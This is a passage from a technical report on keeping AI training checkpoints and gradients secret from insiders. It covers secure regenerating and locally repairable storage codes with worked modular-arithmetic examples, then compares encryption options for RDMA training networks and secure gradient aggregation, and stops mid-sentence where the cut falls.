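The four-node MSR example always has the same three helpers, but a similar leak occurs if the software changes the multipliers. Suppose that in a second repair of node 1, each survivor adds its first number to twice its second. Node 2 now sends 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5, and the replacement can still rebuild the same content. But an insider who read the traffic from both repairs now knows that r₁ + r₂ = 1 and r₁ + 2r₂ = 3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives r₂ = 2, so r₁ = 4. The insider then subtracts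 r₁ and r₂ from node 1's content, 2 and 1, and gets both secrets, 3 and 4.

Huang and colleagues call a code *stable* if the data one node sends to repair another does not depend on which other nodes help. The MSR and MBR codes that Shah and colleagues use are stable and restore exactly what the failed node stored. An insider who reads the traffic of an MSR repair still sees more symbols than the node stores, but he sees the same ones each time.

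Similar problems can arise when an operator changes the code, for example to save space as data age. *Constructions of Secure Convertible Codes* (2026) considers a reader who sees some symbols from before the change and some from after it. An earlier construction by Zhang and Rashmi is secure if the reader sees only symbols that the change does not alter, but it can fail if the reader combines these with discarded and new ones. A technician who keeps old drives and later gets access to a new node could have such a mixture.

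### When only ciphertext is repaired

None of this leakage matters if the insider can't use the encryption key and the GPU machines encrypt the checkpoint before the storage system encodes it. The operators can then choose the cheapest code, even one with functional repair or random multipliers.

An insider who can use the key but has no access to most of the storage nodes can still get all the ciphertext he needs from a single Reed–Solomon repair.

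Krawczyk's method stores shares of the key alongside the ciphertext, so a simple repair of a key share also reveals the key. Stinson and Wei's mixing method would prevent this with 3,200 bytes of traffic per key, if the links between the helpers are private. Someone who watched one repair would then have all the ciphertext but only one of the ten key shares needed to decrypt it.

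## How much storage does perfect secrecy cost?

Mixing random numbers into a file can hide it from someone who reads a few nodes, but the random numbers take up space that could have held data. Pawar and colleagues measure how much space is left for data with the *secrecy capacity*, the largest amount of data a storage system can hold under two conditions. A user must be able to recover the data from any k working nodes, and an insider must learn nothing about the data from any ℓ nodes, even if he reads everything they download during repairs.

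For nodes that never fail, the capacity is (k − ℓ)α. A user reads k nodes with α symbols each, and the insider may have read ℓ of the same nodes. Those ℓ nodes must reveal nothing about the data, so only the other k − ℓ nodes can supply it. Shamir's scheme on four nodes, with k = 2, ℓ = 1 and α = 1, reaches this limit by storing one secret symbol.

Repairs lower the limit. The earlier bound on file size came from considering a user who reads k replacement nodes that joined the system one after another. Now suppose an insider reads the first ℓ of these nodes and their repair traffic.

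1. He learns nothing, so all of the data is still unknown to him.
2. If he went on to read the other k − ℓ nodes, he could recover the data like any user. Those nodes must therefore supply all of it.
3. As in the earlier bound, the i-th node supplies at most min((d − i + 1)β, α) symbols beyond what the nodes before it hold.

The secrecy capacity is therefore at most

Σ min((d − i + 1)β, α), for i from ℓ + 1 to k.

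This is the earlier sum without its first ℓ terms, which are the largest. The effect is the same as deleting the compromised nodes, and the source and the user could do no better even if they knew which nodes the insider reads.

In the earlier four-node system, any three nodes must be able to recover the file. Each node stores three symbols, and each of three helpers sends one. For this system, the terms of the sum are 3, 2 and 1.

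| Nodes the insider reads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most data the system can keep secret | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

This example explains the single symbol in the third column. The insider reads nodes 1 and 2. Node 3 fails, and its replacement downloads one symbol each from nodes 1, 2 and 4. If a user then reads nodes 1 and 2 and the replacement, the only information the user gets that the insider lacks is the symbol from node 4.

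### One secret and five random keys

When this system used random network coding, two repairs were enough to reveal the whole file. Pawar and colleagues give a code for the same system that keeps one symbol secret, which is the most the bound allows. The code hides the secret S by adding five random keys to it and storing the sum, Z = S + K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄ + K₅. For example, if S = 3 and the keys are 4, 2, 1, 3 and 2, the sum is 15, so Z is 0 modulo 5.

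| Node | Content | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z, K₁, K₂ | 0, 4, 2 |
| 2 | Z, K₃, K₄ | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 | K₁, K₃, K₅ | 4, 1, 2 |
| 4 | K₂, K₄, K₅ | 2, 3, 2 |

Each symbol is stored on two nodes, and any two nodes have exactly one symbol in common, so together they hold five of the six symbols. Someone who reads nodes 1 and 2 lacks K₅ and can work out only that S = 0 − 4 − 2 − 1 − 3 − K₅, which is −K₅ modulo 5. Since K₅ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, so is S. Someone who reads nodes 3 and 4 has all five keys but lacks Z. Any three nodes hold all six symbols, and a user who reads them can subtract the keys from Z to get 3.

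When node 1 fails, its replacement copies Z from node 2, K₁ from node 3 and K₂ from node 4. It downloads exactly what it stores, and any later repair of the same node would download the same three symbols, so the insider gains nothing by reading repair traffic or waiting for more failures.

The design extends to any number of nodes. An ordinary erasure code mixes the secrets with the random keys to produce one symbol for every pair of nodes, and both nodes in the pair store a copy. Any k nodes then hold enough symbols to recover everything. Pawar and colleagues prove that this design reaches the bound when all surviving nodes help with each repair and the operator limits repair traffic but not storage.

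In the small example, 12 stored symbols protect one secret symbol. They could hold six symbols of data if there were no insider, or three secret symbols if nodes never failed. If k and ℓ stay fixed, adding nodes raises the share of capacity that remains toward 1 − ℓ/k. With k = 10 and one compromised node, that limit is 90%, and a system of 16 nodes already keeps 86%.

### Five secrets on six nodes

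A code that needs every surviving node for a repair is inconvenient when some machines are busy or switched off. Shah and colleagues give MBR codes that reach the secrecy capacity for any n, k and d. Their example has six nodes. Any three must be enough to recover the file, and a repair uses any four helpers. Each node stores four symbols, and each helper sends one. The terms of the sum are 4, 3 and 2, so the system can hold nine symbols of data, or five if the data must stay secret from an insider who reads one node.

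To protect against that insider, the code arranges four random symbols and five secret ones in a square:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
| r₂ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| r₃ | s₂ | s₄ | s₅ |
| r₄ | s₃ | s₅ | 0 |

The square is symmetric, so each row equals the column with the same number. Working modulo 7, node i multiplies the four rows by 1, i, i² and i³, adds them column by column, and stores the four sums. Suppose the random symbols are 2, 5, 1 and 3, and the secrets are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 5.

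| Node | Row multipliers | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 1 | 5, 3, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 6 | 2, 0, 4, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 2, 1 | 6, 6, 6, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 4, 6 | 0, 6, 6, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 6, 1, 6 | 2, 6, 6, 0 |

A user who reads three nodes starts with the last number on each. These numbers depend only on r₄, s₃ and s₅, so he has three equations for three unknowns. He subtracts what he has found from the other columns and solves those in the same way.

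To repair node 1, each helper multiplies its four numbers by node 1's row multipliers and sends the sum. Those multipliers are all 1, so nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 add their numbers and send 3, 1, 0 and 5. Because the square is symmetric, the four sums give four equations for the four numbers that node 1 held, and the replacement solves them to get 4, 2, 0 and 2. Any other four helpers would give the same result.

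### A proof in three steps

Shah and colleagues use an argument that later papers reuse to prove that the insider learns nothing. Let U be the secret data, E everything the insider reads, and R the number of random symbols. The entropy H(E) is the uncertainty about E, measured in symbols, and H(E|U) is the uncertainty that remains once U is known.

In the first step, they show that an insider who somehow knew all the secrets could compute all the random symbols. Someone who reads node 1 sees

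- r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ = 4
- r₂ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 2
- r₃ + s₂ + s₄ + s₅ = 0
- r₄ + s₃ + s₅ = 2

If he knew the secrets, he could subtract them from the last three equations to get r₂, r₃ and r₄, and then use the first to get r₁.

Next, they show that the insider reads at most R independent symbols, so H(E) ≤ R. In this example, he reads four numbers, and there are four random symbols.

The last step combines these facts. For someone who knows the secrets, the only uncertainty left in E comes from the random symbols. Since E would then reveal all R of them, H(E|U) = R. The information that E gives about the secrets is

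I(U; E) = H(E) − H(E|U) ≤ R − R = 0.

Information can't be negative, so the insider learns exactly zero about the data. The random symbols account for all four numbers he sees. With only three random symbols, he would learn something about the data from those numbers.

Protecting against an insider who reads two nodes takes seven random symbols, which fill the first two rows and columns of the square and leave room for two secrets. Seven are enough even though the insider now reads eight numbers, because one of the eight is redundant. The symbol that node 1 would send to repair node 2 always equals the one that node 2 would send to repair node 1, and both are 3 in the example.

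### MSR codes under repair readers

With an MBR code it makes no difference whether the insider reads a node's content or its repairs. MSR codes, which store less on each node, lose more secrecy to someone who reads repairs. Shah and colleagues' MSR code keeps

(k − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(α − ℓ₂β)

symbols secret from an insider who reads the content of ℓ₁ nodes and both the content and the repairs of ℓ₂ others. The first factor counts the nodes a user reads that the insider doesn't. Each of these has sent β symbols to every repair that the insider watched, and the second factor subtracts them.

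The table compares this MSR code with the MBR code above, both on six nodes with k = 3 and d = 4. The MSR code has α = 2 and β = 1, so it stores 12 symbols in total, while the MBR code stores 24.

| What the insider reads | Secret symbols, MSR | Stored per secret | Secret symbols, MBR | Stored per secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2.0 | 9 | 2.7 |
| One node's content | 4 | 3.0 | 5 | 4.8 |
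| One node's content and repairs | 2 | 6.0 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Two nodes' content and repairs | 0 | – | 2 | 12.0 |

The MSR code uses less space than the MBR code if the insider sees no repairs, but more if he sees one. Huang and colleagues note the same reversal in earlier work by Tandon and others, which found that for some system sizes secure MBR codes hold more secret data in the same space than secure MSR codes. An operator who chose an MSR code to save space might therefore save nothing once he adds protection against insiders who read repair traffic.

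Shah and colleagues didn't know whether a better MSR code was possible. In *Optimal Locally Repairable and Secure Codes for Distributed Storage Systems*, Rawat, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2012) proved that it isn't when the insider reads the repairs of a single node. Huang and colleagues later settled the question for more nodes, but only for linear codes in which each helper sends one symbol. In a linear code, nodes store and send only sums of symbols, with fixed multipliers. When each helper sends one symbol, the symbols a node sends for two different repairs are either independent or completely redundant. Huang and colleagues showed that they are independent, up to a limit that depends on d and k. Larger messages can overlap in part, so a better code may still be possible.

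### Repairs that overlap

Suppose each surviving node stores four symbols, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and has to send half of them for each repair. To repair node A, it sends the symbols whose labels start with 0, which are 00 and 01. To repair node B, it sends those whose labels end in 0, which are 00 and 10. An insider who watches both repairs sees 00 twice and never sees 11. If the node had sent 10 and 11 for the second repair, the insider would have seen all four symbols.

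Longer labels extend the trick to more nodes. When every surviving node helps, a helper sends 1/(n − k) of its content, and each further repair exposes only that fraction of what was still hidden. The amount of data that stays secret is

(k − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) × (1 − 1/(n − k))^ℓ₂ × α.

Goparaju and others proved that no MSR code with linear repair from all survivors can do better. Rawat and colleagues had a code that met this limit, but when the insider watched repairs of two or more nodes, it was secure only if those nodes belonged to a fixed set of k. *A Note on Secure Minimum Storage Regenerating Codes* (Rawat, 2018) removed that restriction using an MSR code by Ye and Barg. The note's proof and the earlier paper support the k − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ used above, but several of the note's formulas misprint it as k − ℓ₁ + ℓ₂.

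In a small example from Rawat and colleagues, five nodes store four symbols each, and any three nodes are enough to recover the file's 12 symbols. An insider reads the contents of node 1 and the traffic that repairs node 2. This gives him the four symbols on node 1, the four on node 2, which he can compute, and two of the four on node 3, for a total of ten. The symbols that nodes 4 and 5 send for the repair add nothing independent of these ten, so two symbols can stay secret.

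These codes mix in random symbols using a relative of Shamir's scheme. The secrets and the random symbols together define a curve, and the system stores points on it. The curve is chosen so that the sum of any two of its values is also one of its values. Any sums the storage code forms therefore only give the insider more points on the curve, and he gets just enough points to determine the random symbols if he already knew the secrets.

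This property requires very large symbols. For 16 nodes, any ten of which can recover the file, the construction in Rawat's note divides each node's content into 6¹⁵ symbols, or about 470 billion. Each symbol must consist of at least 4.7 trillion small numbers. Each node would therefore have to store more than 10²⁴ bytes, or a trillion terabytes. The construction has no practical use for a system of this size, but the formula gives a limit to compare other codes with.

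Shah and colleagues' MSR code can't be used on those 16 nodes either, because it needs at least 2k − 2 helpers. That is 18 when k is 10, and only 15 nodes remain after one fails. Their MBR code doesn't have this restriction and can work on single bytes.

### The bill for a 14 TB checkpoint

The next table gives the total storage needed to keep the whole 14 TB checkpoint secret, calculated from the formulas. The checkpoint is stored on 16 nodes, any ten of which can recover it, and all 15 surviving nodes help in each repair.

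| Nodes the insider reads | Content only, MSR | Content and repairs, best possible linear MSR | Content and repairs, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 TB | 22.4 TB | 32 TB |
| 1 | 24.9 TB | 29.9 TB | 37.3 TB |
| 2 | 28 TB | 40.3 TB | 44.2 TB |
| 3 | 32 TB | 55.3 TB | 53.3 TB |
| 5 | 44.8 TB | 111 TB | 84 TB |
| 9 | 224 TB | 1,156 TB | 560 TB |
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Protecting against a technician who takes home one drive requires only 2.5 TB more storage than the plain code. If an insider can watch the repairs of five nodes, even the better of the two designs needs nearly four times the storage of the plain code.

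From three nodes upwards, the MBR code needs less storage than any linear MSR code could. It also has much less repair traffic. In the three-node case, one repair downloads 3.3 TB, compared with 8.6 TB for the MSR code. An operator protecting against this insider therefore doesn't have to choose between low storage and low traffic, as they would without secrecy.

The determinant codes by Elmahdy, Kleckler and Mohajer fall between the two extremes. They offer a range of compromises between storage and repair traffic for systems in which a repair uses exactly k helpers, with versions secure against content readers and against repair readers. With only k helpers, an MSR repair has to download the whole file, so an operator worried about repair readers has to move towards the MBR end of the range. Huang and colleagues report that, for some system sizes, Tandon and others found the MBR point to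 be the only efficient choice against repair readers.

### Codes that repair within small groups

Operators of large systems may prefer to involve only a few machines in each repair. Locally repairable codes do this by dividing the nodes into groups and rebuilding a lost node from others in its group. For example, two groups of four nodes might hold six nodes' worth of data, with any three nodes in a group determining the fourth.

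This convenience greatly reduces how much data can be kept secret. The replacement downloads everything the other three nodes in its group store, so one repair reveals the whole group. The secrecy capacity falls from six nodes' worth to five if an insider reads the content of one node, and to three if he reads the traffic of one repair. Rawat and colleagues prove that with one spare node per group, each observed repair can reduce the capacity as much as reading r nodes, where r is the number of nodes that a repair contacts. They reduce the loss by putting more spare nodes in each group and using an MSR code inside it.

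Some codes also allow a *global repair*, which uses data from other groups when too many nodes in one group fail. The main example in *Secure Storage using Maximally Recoverable Locally Repairable Codes* (Janz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 15 nodes in three groups of five, which store seven independent symbols. Each group can repair two failures by itself. The insider reads one node and everything that one other group stores or receives. That gives him four independent symbols and leaves three that could stay secret. But if three nodes fail in the group he watches, an ordinary global repair downloads enough data for him to reconstruct the whole file.

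Janz and colleagues give each group a processor that combines the group's contribution into one symbol for each node that needs a global repair. In their *direct* scheme, every processor sends this symbol straight to the damaged group. In the *forwarded* scheme, each processor adds its symbol to the total it received and passes the new total to the next group. In the example, both schemes keep one of the seven symbols secret.

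Forwarding does better in larger systems because the damaged group receives only the totals. By their formulas, a system with ten groups, seven nodes per local repair and three global spares stores 67 independent symbols. Against someone who watches one whole group, the direct scheme keeps 36 symbols secret and the forwarded scheme keeps 57, compared with 60 if global repairs never happened. Forwarding is slower, however, because each group has to wait for the one before it. The processors are also attractive targets because each can read the nodes in its group.

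### Two rounds of messages

All the MSR limits above assume that each helper computes its message only from its own content. In Stinson and Wei's mixing method, the helpers exchange messages first, so the replacement's incoming traffic reveals only the share it will store. The capacity is then (k − ℓ)α, the same as when the insider reads only the content.

For the 14 TB checkpoint and an insider who reads three nodes, this would reduce total storage from the MBR code's 53.3 TB to 32 TB, or 2 TB per node. But one repair among ten helpers would take 100 messages of 2 TB each, for a total of 200 TB of traffic, compared with 3.3 TB for the MBR code.

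### Weak security

*Weak security* is an alternative to perfect secrecy that needs less storage. It requires only that the insider learn nothing about any individual symbol of the file, though he may learn how symbols are related.

This can be done without losing capacity, because parts of the file can hide each other. For example, four nodes could store a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, where a = 3 and b = 4 are both data. Modulo 5, the nodes hold 2, 1, 0 and 4, the same numbers as in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme. In that example b was a random number, so the four nodes held one symbol of data instead of two. Someone who reads one node still can't tell what a or b is, as long as each was equally likely to be any value.

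Real files rarely meet that condition, and a reader who knows or can guess b can calculate a, just as with ordinary parity nodes. Encrypted data look random enough, but if the insider can't use the key, weak security adds little.

### An administrator who can read ten nodes

No amount of extra storage protects the 16-node system from an insider who reads ten nodes, and a storage administrator in an ordinary cluster can usually log in to all 16.

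That objection is decisive for a cluster with one team of administrators, but the theory started from a different setting. Pawar et al. and Shah et al. both refer to peer-to-peer systems, whose nodes are spread across the internet and belong to different people. Someone who breaks into a few of those machines won't necessarily have access to the others.

A training cluster could imitate this by dividing its nodes into separate administrative domains. Suppose four administrators manage four nodes each. With the MBR code, keeping the 14 TB checkpoint secret from any one of them takes 66 TB of storage. Keeping it secret from any two who collude takes 258 TB. Three together manage 12 nodes, so nothing can keep it secret from them. The domains must also be separate in practice, because a company often manages all its machines through one login system or software installation tool, and whoever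 controls that can read every node.

Encrypting the checkpoint before coding it takes only 22.4 TB of storage and protects it from an insider who can't use the key, however many nodes he reads. Rawat and colleagues argue that coding is easier to manage than encryption, because distributing keys among all the nodes of a storage system is extremely difficult. That is a good argument against having every node encrypt its own disk, but not against having the training software encrypt the checkpoint.

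These codes also remain largely theoretical. Shah and colleagues, Rawat, and Janz and colleagues prove theorems and work through small examples, but they don't measure a running system. Cleversafe's storage system for the museum more closely matches the setting the theory assumes, but it relied on computational secrecy.

### Secrets that must outlast a cipher

Perfect secrecy is easier to justify for data that must stay secret for decades, because it defeats "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. An insider who copies too few nodes can't decrypt the file later, because the data he has are equally consistent with every possible file.

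Whether perfect secrecy is worth the extra storage depends on how likely the encryption is to be broken. AES with a 32-byte key would withstand the best known general quantum attack, which would take around 2¹²⁸ steps. The remaining danger, an unexpected weakness in the cipher, hardly justifies doubling the storage for a checkpoint, but it might justify doubling it for a small collection of patient records in a training set.

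Long storage also weakens the codes' protection, because the limit ℓ applies to the whole life of the file. Over 30 years, operators will discard several generations of drives. Even with exact repair, someone who collects old drives from ten different nodes can reconstruct the file, unless the operators erased the drives or regularly changed the shares.

Two practical details can reduce perfect secrecy to computational secrecy. The first is the source of the random numbers. With the MBR code and an insider who reads three nodes, each save of the 14 TB checkpoint uses 9.3 TB of random data. As with Shamir's scheme, software would probably have to generate this data from a short seed.

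The other is the network, because the machine that encodes the file has to send a share to every node. If ordinary encryption protects those connections, an insider who records the traffic to ten nodes has ten encrypted shares. If the cipher is broken in 20 years, he can decrypt them and recover the file without reading a disk.

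## How can traffic between training nodes be protected?

Gradients and activations travel between machines at every training step and never pass through the storage system, so encrypting checkpoints does not protect them. An operator's options for protecting a connection depend on which of the cluster's networks it uses.

### Three networks

GPUs in the same machine, or in newer systems the same rack, exchange data over short links such as NVLink. An insider needs physical access to circuit boards or rack cabling to tap these links. Some recent hardware encrypts them as part of confidential computing. Nvidia claims its Vera Rubin racks do this, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

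The storage network is the easiest to protect because it carries the least traffic. An ordinary processor core can encrypt each machine's data at the speed of Solar Open's saves, before the data leaves the machine.

Traffic between machines is much harder to protect. Each Solar Open machine could send gradients at up to 3.2 terabits per second, or 400 GB per second. If one core encrypts 4 GB per second, a machine would need 100 cores just for its outgoing traffic. The data also normally bypass the processor, so the network hardware has to encrypt them.

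### Remote direct memory access

Clusters get these speeds from remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. A transfer works as follows:

1. A program on the receiving machine registers a region of memory with its network adapter. The adapter issues a number for the region, the remote key.
2. The program tells its partner the region's address and remote key.
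3. The partner's adapter sends packets that name the address and the key.
4. The receiving adapter checks the key and writes the data straight into memory.

In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) compared RDMA with ordinary network software on 40-gigabit adapters. RDMA moved 37.2 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.74 microseconds, while the ordinary software moved 21.6 gigabits per second with a delay of 8.95 microseconds.

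InfiniBand provides RDMA over its own type of network, while RoCE provides it over Ethernet. Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026), in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, call the current version of RoCE the dominant open standard in production AI clusters. Neither InfiniBand nor RoCE has built-in encryption. The adapter checks that a request's remote key matches, but the key travels in plain text and doesn't encrypt anything. Each packet also has a checksum, which catches transmission errors but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a packet can calculate a new checksum.

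Someone who only listens to the network can therefore read RDMA traffic, but security researchers have mostly studied active attackers. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warned that attackers could guess remote keys and memory addresses, especially where a storage system registers a few very large memory regions, and could then read or overwrite the data in them. It left real attacks to later work. *ReDMArk* (2021) showed how to insert packets into other people's RoCE connections, and *NeVerMore* (2022) did the same on InfiniBand. *NeVerMore* used these attacks against a protocol that lets machines use each other's drives over RDMA, so the problem affects storage networks too. These findings imply that an attacker who controls one machine in a cluster may be able to read the memory of others.

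These studies influenced later designs, and some expensive adapters now encrypt RDMA traffic themselves. But the basic protocol hasn't changed. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes RoCE's headers and contents as exposed and its checks as insufficient.

### The network behind OpenAI's largest runs

In May 2026, OpenAI released MRC, an RDMA protocol it had developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia (OpenAI, *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, 2026). MRC extends RoCE, and OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, 2026). Every data packet contains the memory address and the remote key, so that the receiving adapter can store packets in whatever order they arrive. Sohan and colleagues' list of MRC's mandatory and optional features doesn't include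 encryption. OpenAI and Microsoft may still encrypt the traffic in another layer, for example on each cable.

MRC spreads each connection's packets over many paths, typically 128 to 256, to avoid congestion. A tap on one cable between switches would capture less than 1% of a connection. But in a network with eight parallel sets of switches, the first switch a packet reaches handles about an eighth of the sending machine's traffic.

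Ozarow and Wyner's wiretap model mixes data with random numbers so that a reader who misses some symbols learns nothing. MRC doesn't do this, so each packet holds a plain piece of a gradient or activation, with an address that shows where it belongs. Someone who manages all the switches could collect every packet. Someone probably has that access, because Araujo and colleagues designed the system so that very small teams could run several supercomputers, each with many thousands of switches.

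### MACsec and IPsec

MACsec encrypts traffic one link at a time. Each switch decrypts a packet to forward it, then encrypts it again for the next link. In MRC's two-tier networks, the longest path crosses three switches, so a packet on that path is in plain text three times. MACsec prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but a switch operator can still read all of it.

Network encryption is most useful where cables leave the building. Broadcom (2026) distinguishes networks within a data centre from "scale-across" links of 1 to 100 km between sites. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* predicts that MACsec and IPsec will still protect connections between data centres, even where newer methods protect the traffic inside them.

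IPsec can encrypt a packet's contents all the way from one machine to another, while leaving the addresses that switches need to deliver it readable. The switches' operators therefore can't read the gradients. IPsec is hard to scale because it normally uses a separate key for each pair of machines and each direction. An adapter that communicated with 10,000 others would need 20,000 keys, all in fast memory. In practice, adapters usually communicate with fewer others, because training software arranges most exchanges in groups.

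Sources disagree about whether IPsec is fast enough. Bångsbo and colleagues consider its overhead too high for RDMA. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, both MACsec and IPsec can run at terabit speeds, and their real limitation is a lack of features for large clusters. IPsec's speed probably depends largely on whether the adapter has dedicated encryption circuits.

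### PSP

Google designed PSP to avoid storing so many keys. The receiving adapter keeps a master key and calculates each connection's data key from it and a number that identifies the connection. The sender gets only the data key. Each packet carries the connection's number, so the receiver can recalculate the data key instead of looking it up.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is considering a similar approach for IPsec. Its draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026) says that storing a separate key for every connection can strain an adapter's memory, and lists communication within large computing clusters as one use for derived keys.

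PSP and IPsec protect equally well against switch operators. With PSP, a stolen master key exposes everything sent to the network adapter that uses it, including earlier traffic the thief recorded while that key was in use, whereas a stolen data key exposes one connection.

### Ultra Ethernet's group keys

Ultra Ethernet is a newer Ethernet standard for AI and scientific computing, with its own RDMA protocol and an optional security layer. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes how this layer drew on PSP, IPsec, MACsec and the earlier RDMA studies. Network adapters encrypt packets end to end, so the switches between them don't need to be trusted. Buying Ultra Ethernet equipment doesn't guarantee encryption, because the designers call it optional, although heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* reports that every connection uses it as standard.

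The operator puts adapters into groups called secure domains. A management service gives every member of a domain the same 256-bit key. The adapters can use this domain key directly, or calculate a different key for each sender from the domain key and the sender's address. Either way, each adapter has to store very few keys.

But every member can calculate every other member's keys, so an insider who extracts the domain key from one machine's adapter can decrypt any traffic he can record in that domain. With IPsec, the keys on one machine would expose only that machine's connections. Operators can limit the damage by giving each training job its own domain, but a large job's domain may still cover most of the cluster. Whoever runs the management service can also use it to obtain the keys.

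The shared key makes AES-GCM encryption harder to use safely, because every packet encrypted under the same key needs a different starting value. If two packets use the same value, an eavesdropper can learn how their contents differ and may be able to forge packets. Each packet therefore carries a 64-bit counter, and the designers limit each key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. An adapter sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the higher one in about 17 minutes. If a thousand adapters used the same key directly, they would need a new one a thousand times as often. To avoid constantly redistributing keys, the adapters can derive new sender keys automatically as their counters rise.

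The standard is still being revised. In January 2026, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) corrected an example of how to construct the domain key because it didn't match the reference software. In July, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) clarified how adapters create a value that hides the cipher's starting values.

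### Speeds and remaining readers

Companies that sell the equipment reported most of the high speeds for encrypted traffic. The chip designer Rambus rates its Ultra Ethernet encryption circuits at up to 1.6 terabits per second. The next table compares this figure with the others.

| System | Encrypted? | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC on an 800-gigabit adapter | Not stated | About 770 Gb/s | Measured by Araujo and colleagues |
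| Nvidia's network encryption for Vera Rubin | Yes | Up to 800 Gb/s | Nvidia's claim, reported by Tech Edition |
| Ultra Ethernet encryption circuits | Yes | Up to 1,600 Gb/s | Rambus's specification |
| RDMA through a programmable switch | No | 37.2 Gb/s | Measured by Bångsbo and colleagues |
| Encryption inside the same switch | Yes | Up to 1.9 Gb/s | Measured by Bångsbo and colleagues |

The slow result in the last row comes from an attempt to protect RDMA without buying better adapters. The switch had no encryption circuits, so every packet had to pass through it ten times for each 16 bytes of data. A training cluster needs hundreds of times the speed this design reached, though Bångsbo and colleagues consider it viable for production. The design also leaves the cable between the sender and the switch unprotected, and it puts the key in the switch, which is a poor fit for a cluster if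 the switch operator is the suspected insider. It uses a simple form of AES that turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, so someone reading the traffic could spot repeated data.

Encryption in the adapter adds little data to the traffic. Ultra Ethernet's counter and authentication tag take 24 bytes, or 0.6% of a 4,096-byte packet, and other header fields add a little more. If the makers' claims are correct, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave training traffic unencrypted. The remaining differences concern the keys.

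| Method | Encrypts between | Who holds the keys | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Two ends of one link | Adapters and switches | Switch operators; root on the end machines |
| IPsec | Two machines | Those two machines | Root on either machine |
| PSP | Two adapters | Receiver has the master key, sender has one data key | Root on either machine; anyone with the master key |
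| Ultra Ethernet | All adapters in a domain | Every member and the management service | Root on the end machines; anyone with the domain key |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that a cluster needs several of these methods. That makes sense for traffic that crosses different networks, but adding MACsec underneath IPsec wouldn't stop someone with root on a GPU machine from reading the gradients in memory, before the adapter encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

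A switch operator can still see which nodes communicate with each other, when, and how much data they exchange. The operator may be able to estimate the model's number of parameters from the size of an all-reduce, much as someone can from the size of an encrypted checkpoint.

### Adding gradients without reading them

Under all four methods, the receiving machine can read the data sent to it. During an all-reduce, that data may include the individual gradient of another data-parallel group. Secure aggregation lets machines calculate the sum of the gradients without seeing the individual ones. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 for federated learning, where participants send gradients to a central server.

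Suppose three nodes have the gradients 3, 4 and 1, again modulo 5. Each pair agrees on a random number, or mask. Nodes 1 and 2 share the mask 2, nodes 1 and 3 share 4, and nodes 2 and 3 share 1. In each pair, the lower-numbered node adds the mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it.

| Node | Gradient | With masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 − 2 + 1 | 3 |
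| 3 | 1 | 1 − 4 − 1 | 1 |

The server adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which is 3 modulo 5. The true gradients have the same total, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns only this total. There are 25 sets of three gradients that add up to 3 modulo 5, and each is consistent with the messages for exactly five choices of masks, so the messages don't change how likely these sets are relative to one another.

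If node 3 secretly gives the server its gradient and both its masks, the server can remove those masks from the other nodes' messages, which leaves 0 and 2. The mask that nodes 1 and 2 share still hides their individual gradients. The server learns only that they add up to 2, which it could have worked out by subtracting node 3's gradient from the total. If node 2 also helps, the server can calculate node 1's gradient as 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5. No choice of masks can prevent this, because the total and the other two gradients are enough to calculate node 1's gradient.

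Gradients are fractions, and computers round their sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition. The masks cancel exactly only in whole-number arithmetic, so the software has to convert the gradients to whole numbers first.

### How many masks?

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the cheapest possible scheme with perfect secrecy in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. Suppose N participants send data to a server, and up to T of them may collude with it. For each number in the final sum, the participants must generate at least

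N(N − 1) / (N − T)

random numbers between them, and send at least as many to each other in advance. They must also send N masked numbers to the server. With three participants and one possible colluder, the formula gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 random numbers, exactly the three masks in the example. If nobody colludes, two are enough. Yi and colleagues also give a scheme that reaches all these limits at once, using only masks that pairs of participants share.

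The numbers become very large for a real model such as Solar Open. In its training run, six groups each computed a gradient for 102 billion parameters, which takes 204 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the groups had sent their gradients to a central server with perfect secrecy, every training step would have needed the following:

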